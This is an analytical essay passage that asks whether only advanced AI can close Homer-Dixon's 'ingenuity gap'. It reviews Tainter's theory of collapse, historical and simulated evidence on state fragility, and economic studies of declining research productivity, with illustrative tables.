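# Is There an Ingenuity Gap That Only Advanced AI Can Close?

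## What the ingenuity gap is, and what is claimed about AI

A society has an ingenuity gap when it needs more practical ideas to solve its problems than it produces and puts to use. The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995) introduced the concept in *The Ingenuity Gap* to explain why some poor countries adapt to scarce water, cropland and forests while others slide into poverty and violence. He later applied it to the whole world. Some writers and technology executives now claim that people will not close the gap unaided, and that only advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, can close it in time. The 1995 article does not discuss AI, and the claim that AI is needed to close the gap requires additional premises.

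### Ingenuity as a factor of production

Economists traditionally explained output by labor, capital and land. In 1957 Robert Solow found that growth in labor and capital left a sizable part of economic growth unexplained, and he attributed the rest to technology. Some economists credit a better-trained workforce instead. Paul Romer, a leader of new growth theory, disagrees, and Homer-Dixon sides with him. Romer argues that many people can use the same idea at once. A chemist can work in only one laboratory at a time, but every laboratory in the world can use the formula the chemist writes down, even after the chemist dies. Ideas may therefore cost a great deal to produce once and almost nothing to copy, and a society can accumulate them without limit.

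Homer-Dixon defines ingenuity as ideas that people apply to practical problems, and treats it as a factor of production alongside the traditional ones. The ideas need not be new, so an old irrigation method counts if farmers use it. More ingenuity means more ideas in use, however well or badly they work. Homer-Dixon admits that this is odd given what the word normally means.

He departs from Romer mainly by counting ideas about society as well as ideas about things. Technical ingenuity deals with the physical world and can produce, for instance, a grain that grows in eroded soil. Social ingenuity deals with institutions and cooperation. A country that expects more frequent food shortages can, without new technology, arrange emergency credit and agree in advance on transfers from regions with a surplus.

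Social ingenuity also has to come first. Inventors need markets that reward them, agencies that fund them, universities that train them and courts that enforce their contracts, and somebody has to design and maintain these institutions. Homer-Dixon writes, "Society therefore needs ingenuity to get ingenuity." A country with poor institutions cannot solve its problems simply by inventing more, because those institutions hold back invention.

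### Requirement and supply

To say that a society has too little ingenuity, one needs a standard for how much is enough. Homer-Dixon uses the "constant-satisfaction requirement", which is the least ingenuity that would keep people, taken together, as satisfied as they are now despite the scarcity they face. He calls this benchmark arbitrary, and the amount of ingenuity it requires depends on how far ahead one looks. A fishing nation that takes more fish than the sea replaces can keep everyone content for some years by running down the stock. To keep them content for a century, it has to work out now how to live on what the sea replaces each year, which is a much harder problem.

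Supply is the amount of ingenuity the society delivers. People must first generate a possible solution and then deliver it by putting it into effect. A drought-resistant seed that never leaves the research station adds nothing to supply. A shortage can arise at either stage.

Homer-Dixon expects scarcity to increase the need for ingenuity because natural resources depend so heavily on one another. A country that loses its forests loses timber, and it may also lose soil, steady rivers, hydropower and, once silt reaches the coast, fisheries. Managers respond by running the remaining resources more efficiently, with less slack, so a shock in one place spreads faster to others. Scarcity can also increase the supply of ingenuity, since higher prices reward people who find substitutes. Optimists such as the economist Julian Simon base their argument on this response, and Homer-Dixon cites a study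 of the Machakos District in Kenya that supports them. He accepts that scarcity can have this effect but doubts that it always works fast enough, and he gives four reasons why it may not.

1. Market failure. Nobody owns an ocean ecosystem or a rainfall pattern, so prices understate what people destroy when they use it, and the reward for a solution is too small. Inventors also capture only part of the benefit of their ideas, since others can copy them.
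2. Social friction. Small groups with narrow interests organize faster than large ones, as the economist Mancur Olson argued, and scarcity provokes them to defend what they have. They then block the reforms that would relieve the scarcity.
3. Shortage of capital, both money and trained people. For every million inhabitants, sub-Saharan Africa had roughly 45 research scientists and engineers in 1980, against 2,900 in developed countries.
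4. Constraints on science. Human minds can grasp only so much of a complicated system, research grows more expensive as it advances, discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and social turmoil wrecks the institutions in which scientists work.

Market failure and social friction reduce the supply of ingenuity. They also increase the need for it, because a government then has to repair the market or get around the lobby. Human cognitive limits, which matter most to the later argument about AI, are only one part of the last of the four obstacles. Most of the obstacles would remain even if everyone suddenly became much cleverer.

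Homer-Dixon could not say how large the gap is in practice. He writes that he has no precise measure of ingenuity and that his argument is "heuristic and illuminative, not quantitative," though he expected researchers to find measures eventually. He also leaves open whether the obstacles are large enough to matter, and under what conditions they make supply grow more slowly than the requirement. The lack of measures is a serious weakness because, without separate measures of supply and requirement, it is tempting to infer a gap from any unsolved problem and then use the gap to explain why the problem is unsolved. Homer-Dixon also argues that even an adequate supply would not guarantee satisfaction, since much depends on who benefits from the ideas and what they use them for.

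### From poor countries to the whole world

The 1995 article predicts that some societies will keep up and others, mainly poor ones, will not. Rich countries might enjoy falling grain prices while scarcity contributes to civil war elsewhere. Homer-Dixon's 2000 book, *The Ingenuity Gap*, reuses the article's title but drops most of its geographical limits. In the book, poor countries are still the most exposed, but rich ones are "not immune." The Carnegie Endowment (2000), summarizing a talk Homer-Dixon gave that November, lists gaps at three levels: climate change and financial crises, then failing health care systems, and finally individuals who have more information than they can handle.

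Scarcity also became just one of several reasons for the rising requirement. *Ingenuity Theory*, Homer-Dixon's lecture to the Royal Society, puts more weight on the complexity and speed of the systems people have built. For example, engineers improve a car engine by adding pollution controls and computerized fuel injection, which make the car easier to drive but much harder to repair. An owner who could once fix it now needs a specialist, who may need another specialist. Corporations and governments add layers in much the same way. (The archaeologist Joseph Tainter has a related theory that added complexity brings a society smaller and smaller benefits.) The requirement is the ingenuity needed to keep people satisfied, so it also rises when they come to want more, even if nothing has become scarcer.

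The lecture moves the human brain to the front of the chain that supplies ingenuity, ahead of science, markets and politics. Homer-Dixon suggests that today's economic and technological systems may exceed what the brain evolved to handle. The lecture still repeats that social ingenuity matters more than technical ingenuity, although a reader who starts from the brain's limits can easily arrive at AI as the remedy. The Carnegie summary calls human creativity "nearly infinite" and locates the shortfall in creating, implementing and delivering solutions.

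Homer-Dixon's main recommendation in the lecture is to slow the growth of the requirement for ingenuity, by using fewer materials and building more slack into power grids, food supplies and finance. His book says that a society can close a gap by reducing the requirement, raising the supply, or both, and observes that people tend to think of supply first. In *Are We Running Out of Ingenuity?*, the philosopher James Gerrie (2005) replies that Homer-Dixon's vocabulary encourages this habit and so works against his advice, because "gap" suggests a deficit to fill and hardly anyone is against ingenuity. The criticism seems fair, and it applies more strongly to anyone who infers the need for a new source of ideas directly from the existence of a gap.

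### A worked example

A gap can open even while supply is growing, as Homer-Dixon pointed out in Times Higher Education when the book appeared. As an invented example, suppose that requirement and supply both start at 100, and that the requirement grows 3% a year while supply grows 2%. After ten years the requirement is 134 and supply is 122, which leaves a gap of about 12. The table adds two possible remedies, both applied at the start. One is a one-time boost that raises supply by half, after which supply continues to grow at 2%. The other is a lasting rise in supply's growth rate to 3%.

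| Year | Requirement | Supply, no remedy | Supply, one-time 50% boost | Supply, growth raised to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 122 | 183 | 134 |
| 20 | 181 | 149 | 223 | 181 |
| 42 | 346 | 230 | 345 | 346 |
| 50 | 438 | 269 | 404 | 438 |

The boost looks far more impressive for decades, but supply eventually falls behind again. This happens when 1.5 × 1.02ᵗ = 1.03ᵗ, which gives t = ln 1.5 ÷ ln(1.03/1.02), or about 42 years. Delaying the boost does not change that date, as long as the boost is applied before then. The rise in the growth rate prevents a gap from opening, though it never produces a surplus.

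Timing matters more for the growth rate. If supply speeds up to 3% only in year ten, it stays about 9% below the requirement unless it then grows faster than the requirement. At 4% a year, catching up would take roughly another decade. Cutting the requirement's growth to 2% at the start would work just as well as raising supply's growth to 3%.

It therefore matters whether AI makes people more productive once or keeps raising the rate at which they solve problems, although a 42-year reprieve would still be valuable. The arithmetic also makes any remedy look more effective than it would be, for two reasons. It treats ingenuity as a single quantity, although a surplus of new materials cannot make up for a shortage of workable treaties, and it assumes that the remedy does not itself increase the need for ingenuity.

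### The claim that only advanced AI will do

The necessity claim holds that an ingenuity gap exists and that only advanced AI can close it in time. It has three parts:

1. The requirement for ingenuity is outrunning the supply.
2. Advanced AI would raise the kind of supply that is short.
3. Nothing else would do so in time.

Each part can be false while the others are true. Problems may be growing no faster than the ability to solve them, in which case AI may be useful but not necessary. Or the gap may be real but lie in putting solutions into practice. If legislatures have workable plans but cannot pass them, an AI that writes better plans does not help much. Or AI may supply what is missing, but something else would also have been enough, such as better institutions, slower growth in the need for ingenuity, or narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. The standard example is AlphaFold,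 Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which TIME describes as able to model proteins "but not much else."

Romer's distinction helps explain why people make this claim about AI. Blueprints have always been easy to copy, unlike the people able to draw them. Software that could do a skilled person's intellectual work would make the problem-solver as easy to copy as the solution, within the limits of computing power. That is a strong reason to expect AI to affect the generation of ideas, but much less reason to expect it to affect their delivery, which depends on lobbies, budgets and public consent.

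Kyrtin Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, defends all three parts in an extreme form. Atreides argues that human "cognitive bandwidth," roughly how much a mind can take in and reason about, is fixed, while the complexity of government keeps growing. Officials who can no longer follow a whole system fall back on mental shortcuts and bias, then add rules to correct the results, which makes the system even more complex. Atreides concludes that new kinds of minds are "required to avoid extinction."

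The evidence for a gap is thin. Atreides cites the United States tariff schedule, which runs to 4,334 pages, and congressional bills of about a thousand pages. Documents this long show that no individual can master everything, but specialists divide the work, and page counts do not measure how well they do it. Another example is the Colorado River, from which southwestern states have allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year since 1922, considerably more than flows through it. People can recognize this shortfall without superhuman intelligence. The difficulty is surely that some users would have to accept less water, which is an example of Homer-Dixon's social friction.

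Atreides argues against several alternatives to advanced AI. Consultants, on this account, have the same limits as the officials who hire them, and narrow AI calculates probabilities without understanding anything. Atreides also argues that simplifying a system works only while someone can still understand all of it, and that linking human brains by computer is further off than AI. Yet Atreides also says that groups of people become effectively superintelligent when they work together in ways that reduce bias. If so, better-organized groups are a rival solution, and Atreides never shows that they would be too slow or too weak.

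The paper also uses an unusual definition of general AI, which requires consciousness, emotional experience and free will. Under this definition, any system without them is a narrow tool, however well it performs. Atreides works at a laboratory that is preparing systems meant to meet the definition, and expects the big technology companies to be the least likely to build one. This makes the paper hard to cite in support of those companies moving faster. In government, the proposed systems would mainly analyze problems and recommend policies. People would still make the decisions, and carrying them out would still depend on the institutions that Atreides considers overwhelmed.

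Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI and robots, makes the claim about the US national debt. The United States owes $38.5 trillion and pays about $1 trillion a year in interest. Fortune (2026) quotes Musk as saying that, apart from AI and robots, "nothing else will solve the national debt." He expects them to raise economic growth enough to make the debt sustainable. Congress could also change taxes and spending, but Musk has given up on politics, so his remark makes more sense as a prediction that Congress will not do so.

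Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, reasons similarly about climate change, though more cautiously. In Billy Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way, and he compared it to the cavalry. He sees no way to solve climate change without more technology, because he does not expect countries to act together quickly enough. In Homer-Dixon's terms, Hassabis expects social ingenuity to fall short and technical ingenuity to take its place. Homer-Dixon would object that technical ingenuity depends on social ingenuity. A cheap new source of energy, for example, would still need permits, financing and a grid.

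Hassabis stops short of the full necessity claim. He speaks of technology "including" AI, which leaves room for other inventions, and of AI helping with problems rather than solving them alone. He is also optimistic only if people build AI correctly. One danger is alignment risk, the chance that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and does serious harm. Hassabis told Perrigo that nobody yet knows enough to quantify this risk, and that he considers it significant. When asked what keeps him up at night, he named international standards and cooperation, between countries and between companies, in the last steps toward general AI. He is counting on AI because he doubts that countries can cooperate on the climate in time, but he thinks making AI safe will take the same kind of cooperation, perhaps within five to ten years.

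## Whether added complexity solves fewer problems over time

The claim that advanced AI is necessary starts from the idea that the need for ingenuity is growing faster than the supply. Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) gives the best-known historical reason to expect this. Tainter argues that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, and that each further step tends to take more resources and achieve less. A society in that position can keep producing solutions and still fall behind, because it no longer has the resources to support them. Complexity here means the number of distinct roles, institutions and rules in a society and the organization that holds them together, and collapse means a sudden, pronounced loss of complexity.

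### Four propositions and a curve

Tainter builds the theory on four propositions:

1. Human societies are problem-solving organizations. When crops fail or enemies cross the border, they add officials, soldiers, records and rules.
2. Social and political systems need energy to keep going.
3. Greater complexity costs more per head, since farmers have to feed all the specialists who do not farm.
4. Investment in complexity often reaches a point where its marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of investment, begins to decline.

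The argument depends mostly on the claim about marginal returns, which Tainter explains by saying that people use the easiest and most general solutions first. They farm good land before poor land, and rely on broad knowledge before they train narrow specialists. He says the same of scientific research. Much of the later effort also only maintains or restores existing living standards. If food production drops below about 2,000 calories per person per day, a society may farm more intensively and hire more managers merely to get back to 2,000. Homer-Dixon's constant-satisfaction requirement describes the same situation, in which people use more resources but are no better off than before.

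The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the shape of Tainter's curve.

| Investment in complexity | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 65 | 35 |
| 30 | 90 | 25 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 90 | −10 |

Early investment in complexity brings large benefits. After 20 units, each further step still brings the society a gain, but a smaller one each time, and Tainter thinks the society becomes steadily more vulnerable from about this point. At 60 units, it has invested twice as much as at 30 but gets no more benefit.

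A society at this stage can break down because it has no reserves. Every large society faces local crop failures and border fights, which it can plan for, but sooner or later it also faces a major drought or invasion. If it has already spent its surplus on routine operations, it has to meet the emergency out of its current budget, which leaves it weaker for the next crisis even if it succeeds.

The other danger is that parts of the society will want to leave. Taxes go up while roads, irrigation and defenses deteriorate, so provinces and social groups see less reason to belong. Some rebel, and others stop caring whether the state survives. The government then spends more of its shrinking income on persuading or coercing them, which makes belonging even less worthwhile.

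### Rome

Tainter applies the theory to the Western Roman Empire, the Maya of the southern lowlands and the Chaco society of the American Southwest. Rome is the clearest case. Conquest was extremely profitable at first because the Romans took surpluses that other Mediterranean peoples had accumulated, but they could seize each treasury only once. When the conquests stopped, Rome still had to govern and garrison the provinces for centuries.

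Emergencies then cost more than the yearly budget could cover. The government taxed more heavily and put less silver in the denarius, its standard silver coin, between the first and third centuries AD. The taxes damaged the farms that paid them, and as the empire grew poorer, more invasions succeeded, so the government had to raise taxes again. In Gaul, groups known as the Bagaudae revolted. Elsewhere, overtaxed peasants did little to resist the invaders, and some Romans even helped them.

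Comparing Rome's defeats gives the argument some support. Rome survived military disasters in the war against Hannibal in the late third century BC. Its loss at the battle of Hadrianople in AD 378 was smaller relative to the size and wealth of the state, but did severe damage. The invasions of the early fifth century were also smaller than some that Rome had defeated in the third. The size of the shock alone therefore cannot explain the outcome. The Germanic kingdoms that later took over dealt with similar threats and spent less doing it.

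In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) point out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions that Rome was exhausting its silver and gold mines in Spain. Mining and industry collapsed during the third-century crisis, so Roman coins may have lost silver partly because silver was scarce. Bardi and colleagues accept that the data do not prove depletion was the cause. If it was, a leaner administration would not have solved the problem.

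Tainter also has no direct measure of what Romans got for each additional official or legion. He has to infer declining returns largely from the troubles they are supposed to explain. Homer-Dixon has the same difficulty with the ingenuity gap. The comparison of defeats helps because it shows that something inside the empire had changed, but it does not identify what.

The table shows why Tainter calls collapse an "economizing process". A society that falls from 60 units of complexity to 30 loses no benefits and halves its costs. He therefore rejects the common view that collapsed societies failed to adapt. For many farmers, he thinks, getting rid of an expensive government was a sensible adaptation, at least in the short run. Collapse is possible only for a society without strong rivals, since otherwise a neighbor takes over. He admits that it is a disaster for people who cannot produce their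 own food. They were a minority in the ancient world but are almost everyone in a rich country today, so the reassuring part of the theory does not apply to the present.

### Whether machine intelligence would be a subsidy

A society can postpone all this if it finds a new source of energy, whether by conquering its neighbors or by exploiting a fuel such as coal or oil. Tainter says that such a subsidy can reverse the decline in marginal returns for a time, or at least fund complexity while returns keep falling. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), which applies Tainter to computing, adds that innovation can also delay the decline, and that modern economies rely on innovation far more than the ancient societies he studied did.

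There is a good argument that cheap machine intelligence would subsidize complexity. Tainter attributes much of the rising cost of complexity to the growing expense of educating specialists. Software that does a specialist's work doesn't need to be educated again each time it is copied. If AI halved the price of every unit of complexity in the table, a society with 50 units would pay what it used to pay for 25 and could save the difference for emergencies. Those savings would matter because a lack of reserves is one of the things that destroys the societies Tainter describes.

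But another office that serves no purpose would still add nothing, even if software ran it more cheaply. If the society spent its savings on more offices, it could end up paying as much as before, with more complexity to maintain and less benefit from it. To change the shape of the curve, AI would have to find better solutions or simplify old ones, not just run existing ones at lower cost. Coal and conquest supplied energy, whereas AI consumes it and needs specialists to build and supervise it. AI counts as a subsidy only if it saves or helps produce more than the energy and specialists cost.

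None of the societies Tainter studied had a cheap substitute for trained people, so his cases cannot settle the question. The closest precedents are probably writing and money, which let governments store and use far more information than people could remember.

### Information and the size of states

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) examines how such tools developed as states grew. It uses Seshat, a database of historical societies, with data on 285 polities from 30 regions between the Neolithic and the eve of industrialization. Other researchers had already condensed 51 variables into nine measures, some of scale, such as population and territory, and others of information processing, such as writing, texts and money. They had also found that a single axis of general development accounts for 77% of the variation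 among polities. Shin and colleagues studied the next most important axis, which accounts for only 6% but separates societies that are large for their level of development from those that are good at handling information.

Shin and colleagues found that societies develop in three phases. Societies at first grow mainly in size. At what the researchers call the Scale Threshold, writing, money and texts begin to improve faster than size increases. After a second point, the Information Threshold, size again grows faster. Japan's Kansai region crossed the Information Threshold between about AD 400 and 500. By 600 it had a national treasury and was adopting Chinese script and fiscal policies, and its dominant clan had greatly expanded its territory. In this sample, the Cuzco region under the Inca was the only one in the Americas to cross it. The Inca had no writing, but they kept records with the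 quipu, a device made of knotted cords.

This is the most encouraging historical evidence for anyone who thinks better information processing can lift a limit on what societies do. It suggests that a state can outgrow its ability to process information about itself, and that new tools then allow it to grow further. Shin and colleagues also propose that some societies that collapsed without an obvious outside cause may have failed because their information processing lagged behind. More intelligence would have helped more directly under this explanation of collapse than under any other.

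Seshat has too few cases to test the proposal. The thresholds come mainly from reading patterns off graphs, and several important societies, including the Maya and the Aztecs, are missing from the sample. The measures may also top out among the most developed states, which would make those states look more alike than they were. The growth beyond the Information Threshold is in the size of the state, and a larger state does not necessarily solve its people's problems better.

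### Whether states weaken with age

If complexity builds up over time and its returns decline, older states should be more likely to end than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Their two datasets cover 324 premodern states (MOROS) and 291 polities (from Seshat), according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

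In both datasets, the lifespans of states cluster around 200 years. If states did not age, their yearly risk of ending, λ, would be constant, and the number surviving after *t* years would shrink in proportion to exp(−λ*t*). More states would then end in their first decades than in any later period of the same length. Scheffer and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which the risk rises for about two centuries and then levels off. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study found a constant risk, but it had far fewer cases (42 empires).

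The apparent aging may be partly an illusion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, notes that a state that lasted ten years may have left few traces, and that historians may classify it as a revolt. Seshat also records most societies at 100-year intervals, so a short-lived one can fall between two entries. Wand assumed that the risk of ending never changes, but that the chance of a state getting into the data rises with its lifespan as 1 − exp(−λₚ*t*), where λₚ sets how quickly that chance grows. Multiplying the two expressions gives

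exp(−λ*t*) − exp(−(λ + λₚ)*t*)

for the pattern that historians would observe. This starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines, even though no state in the model grows weaker with age. It fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the aging model does, and the Seshat data slightly worse. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but the data cannot clearly tell fragile old states from forgotten young ones.

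What counts as an "ending" is also unclear. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the dates come from general agreement among experts and mark very different events. Some states lost all their political and economic institutions. Others changed their form of government, as Rome did when the Republic became the Empire, or changed only their ruling family. Tainter's theory is about the loss of complexity, so a coup that leaves the administration intact does not test it.

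Even if states do age, other theories besides Tainter's predict it. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes alongside complexity. The leveling off after 200 years does not quite fit Tainter's theory, since he expects returns on complexity to fall gradually at first and then faster. The surviving states may have found ways to renew themselves, or the fragile ones may simply have gone by then.

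### Simulated collapses

Because historical data are scarce, some researchers have simulated societies to see whether Tainter's mechanism can work. Bardi and colleagues model a society as a chain of stocks. Natural resources feed the economy, the economy supports a bureaucracy (which includes the army, nobles and priests), and everything ends up as pollution. Each flow depends on the size of the stocks it connects, and bureaucracy makes production somewhat more efficient. Their plot of production against bureaucracy rises and then turns down, much like Tainter's curve. The decline follows a different path from the growth, and halving the bureaucracy on the way down does not restore the earlier prosperity, because the resources that supported it are gone.

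The resemblance to Tainter is weaker support than it looks. The model's resources are nonrenewable, so decline is unavoidable, and a simpler version with no separate bureaucracy produces a similar curve. Bardi and colleagues find the pattern again in American whaling from 1820 to 1880, when the fleet kept growing after the catch of sperm oil had begun to fall, but running out of whales seems enough to explain that. They conclude that only "intelligent control" that plans ahead can prevent overexploitation of renewable resources. They did not model such control, and they think societies have rarely, if ever, used it. An AI could help work out how many whales to leave, but whalers would also have had to agree to leave them.

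Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, model complexity more directly. Their society has 400 members, each linked at random to some of the others, who all begin as laborers. Energy output is

*E* = *R*(*N*ₗᵃ + *c N*꜀ᵇ),

where *R* is the available resource, *N*ₗ is the number of laborers working alone, and *N*꜀ is the number working under an administrator. The factor *c* is greater than 1, so coordinated laborers produce more, and the exponents *a* and *b* are below 1, so each additional laborer adds less than the one before. Random shocks reduce the resource at every step, by about 6% on average. Whenever output per head falls below what the society needs, it promotes the best-connected candidate to administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves.

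In the basic model by Schunck and colleagues, the first administrators coordinate many laborers and raise output. Later ones have fewer laborers left to coordinate, and each promotion removes another. Output falls, the shortage triggers another promotion, and eventually everyone is an administrator and nobody produces anything. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that they built this result into the model by assuming that administrators never go back to being laborers. Tainter defends the assumption by arguing that societies have seldom solved problems by voluntarily simplifying themselves.

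Raising *c*, the model's closest equivalent to cleverer management, makes the society last longer, sometimes much longer. But in the paper's mathematical approximation, the society still drifts toward total administration unless people also move back from administration to labor. The drift stops when, on average, at least one of the 400 members changes role at random in each step. With a 2% chance of changing role, however, the society survives with slightly more than half its members in administration and only about half the energy it needs. An AI that made administration more productive would correspond to a higher *c*, while one that let a society do without some of its administrators would address the drift itself, if those administrators could be persuaded to leave.

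### Inequality and competition among elites

Luke Kemp, who compiled MOROS and worked with Scheffer on the study of aging states, thinks the trouble lies in who holds power. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls large societies built on hierarchies "Goliaths". He told The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, that settlements typically begin fairly equal, but that power tends to attract more power. Wealth and authority concentrate until the society is unstable. Kemp links this to overexpansion, environmental depletion, competition among elites and the impoverishment of everyone else. He told Mongabay, in *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), that inequality may itself cause the environmental destruction.

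Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, argues that explanations of this type cannot account for when a society collapses, because class conflict and bad elites are always present. Kemp has a good reply, since his explanation depends on inequality rising over time. Resilience quotes one estimate that inequality in the late Western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of its theoretical maximum. Kemp's explanation fits the Roman evidence about as well as Tainter's. In both, peasants would not fight for the empire because they got little for their taxes. Tainter attributes this to problems having become expensive to solve, and Kemp to the people at the top keeping the proceeds.

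Comparing equally complex societies with different degrees of inequality would separate the effects of complexity from those of inequality. Kemp argued at a Stanford University (2026) event that democracy makes societies more durable and that more equal societies are more likely to survive crises. MOROS cannot confirm this because it records when states ended but not yet why.

If Kemp is right, giving late Roman landowners more intelligence would have done little good and might have helped them extract more. The notes to his interview with El Podcast describe AI as an "accelerant" and mention surveillance alongside it. On his account, how much intelligence a society has matters less than whether ordinary people can use it to hold the powerful in check.

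Peter Turchin, a founder of Seshat, emphasizes conflict within the elite more. In *End Times* (2023), he argues that when wages stagnate and wealth flows upward, the number of people who want positions of power grows much faster than the number of positions. Some of those who lose out lead a discontented population against the government, which by then is often short of money. Turchin and his colleagues look for such cycles over periods of 100 to 300 years, according to Resilience. The lifespans that Scheffer and colleagues found therefore fit his theory as well as they fit Tainter's.

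Better policy advice does not create more elite positions. A more productive economy might ease the conflict if the gains raised ordinary wages. But if AI took over the work of lawyers, analysts and officials, it could leave many educated and ambitious people without the careers they expected, while enriching those who owned the systems. Turchin's theory would then predict more instability, even if the AI was excellent at solving technical problems.

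### How common collapse was

Some archaeologists think these theories all explain something that seldom happened. Guy Middleton argues in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that supposed collapses were often slower and less complete than popular accounts suggest, and that people carried on under new arrangements. Millions of people, for example, still speak Mayan languages. Tainter partly agrees. He says it is uncertain whether the population of the Maya lowlands died out or partly moved elsewhere, and he criticizes his fellow archaeologists for digging mainly in palaces and cities, whose abandonment makes the end of a government look like the end of a society. The dynastic changes in MOROS also suggest that a society can outlast its government.

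If these archaeologists are right, past societies often had enough ingenuity to reorganize themselves, and there is little historical support for the idea that a complex society fails unless it finds a new source of intelligence. But Kemp expects a collapse of today's global system to be longer and more severe than earlier ones, according to Penguin Random House's summary of his book *Goliath's Curse*. In the University of Exeter's announcement of the study of aging states, the researchers also say that some societies lasted much longer than others but "had to reinvent themselves in the process." Such reinvention takes social ingenuity above all, because someone usually profits from the institutions that need to be removed.

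## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Tainter thinks research has diminishing returns, as administration does, because scientists make the easy discoveries first. Economists can test this part of his theory because modern countries record their research spending and economic growth, whereas historians cannot count what each Roman official achieved. Most of the records economists use end before 2020, so they show how well people generated ideas before AI did much research.

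### Growth per researcher

The best-known test comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* It starts from an identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation is true by definition, since research productivity means growth divided by the number of researchers. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure growth in total factor productivity, the residual that Solow attributed to technology. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the average pay of college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired.

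"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2017 working paper, reports that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth fell by a little less than half. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41, or slightly more than 5% a year.

The national figure could be misleading. If companies use extra researchers to develop more products, each product may have no more researchers than before, and those researchers may be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies.

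| Case | Period | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold fall |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 12- to 52-fold fall |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Between a 4-fold fall and a 1.7-fold rise |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | US approvals | 5-fold fall |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 1.2- to 5-fold fall |
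| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 5- to 25-fold fall |

The ranges are wide because the results depend on what counts as research. For corn, productivity fell 52-fold if research includes only work on better seeds, but 12-fold if it also includes work on pests and weeds. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of scientific publications, counting either all of them or only those on clinical trials. This is a rough measure, since scientists who split the same work into more papers would appear to become less productive.

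The decline was not always steady. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Productivity in drug development had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Still, almost every case shows an overall decline, and so do data on companies. Among 469 publicly traded firms that Bloom and colleagues followed over three decades, sales growth per researcher fell by an average factor of nine, and it rose in only 12% of them.

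### What it takes to keep growth steady

At the national rate of decline, research productivity halves about every 13 years. A country that wants steady growth then has to double its research effort every 13 years, which means 16 times as many researchers after 52 years. If a country with a constant workforce starts with 1% of its workers in research, six doublings over 78 years would raise that share to 64%, and a seventh would be impossible because it would require more researchers than there are workers.

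Growth would not stop if the country kept the same number of researchers, though. In the model that Bloom and colleagues favor,

growth = *αA*^(−*β*) × *S*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, *α* is a constant and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Ideas get harder to find because people have already found others, so slower progress also means that the remaining ideas get harder more slowly. With *S* fixed and growth starting at *g*₀, growth after *t* years is *g*₀ ÷ (1 + *βg*₀*t*). The table starts from growth of 1.5% a year and sets *β* so that productivity halves every 13 years when growth is steady.

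| Year | Researchers needed to keep growth at 1.5% | Growth if the number of researchers never rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 13 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 26 | 4,000 | 0.6% |
| 39 | 8,000 | 0.5% |
| 52 | 16,000 | 0.4% |

This is probably the best argument that we need advanced AI to generate enough ideas. People take decades to raise and train, and a country can move only so many of them into research, whereas software is easy to copy. But the argument assumes that society needs steady percentage growth. Homer-Dixon requires only that people stay as satisfied as they are now, and nobody has shown that this takes growth of 1.5% a year, or any other fixed rate.

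Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how they are measured. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions why that should be the benchmark. For chips, output per researcher fell if measured by percentage growth but rose if measured by transistors added. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. On that assumption, each researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971, although the percentage gain per researcher was one-eighteenth as large.

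Constant absolute gains explain only part of the national decline. At 1.5% a year, the economy's productivity roughly triples over the period, so a researcher who always added the same absolute amount would appear to become a third as productive. That leaves more than a tenfold fall to explain. The estimates of *β* show the same contrast, at 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because firms greatly increased the number of researchers in a field where progress was still unusually easy.

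### Why research might get harder

Tainter offers one explanation, which is that scientists run out of easy discoveries. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes the same view, using computer chips as an example. New fields can bring new easy discoveries, which may be why cancer research improved before it declined. But if new fields fully made up for the old ones, research productivity would have held steady across the economy, and it did not.

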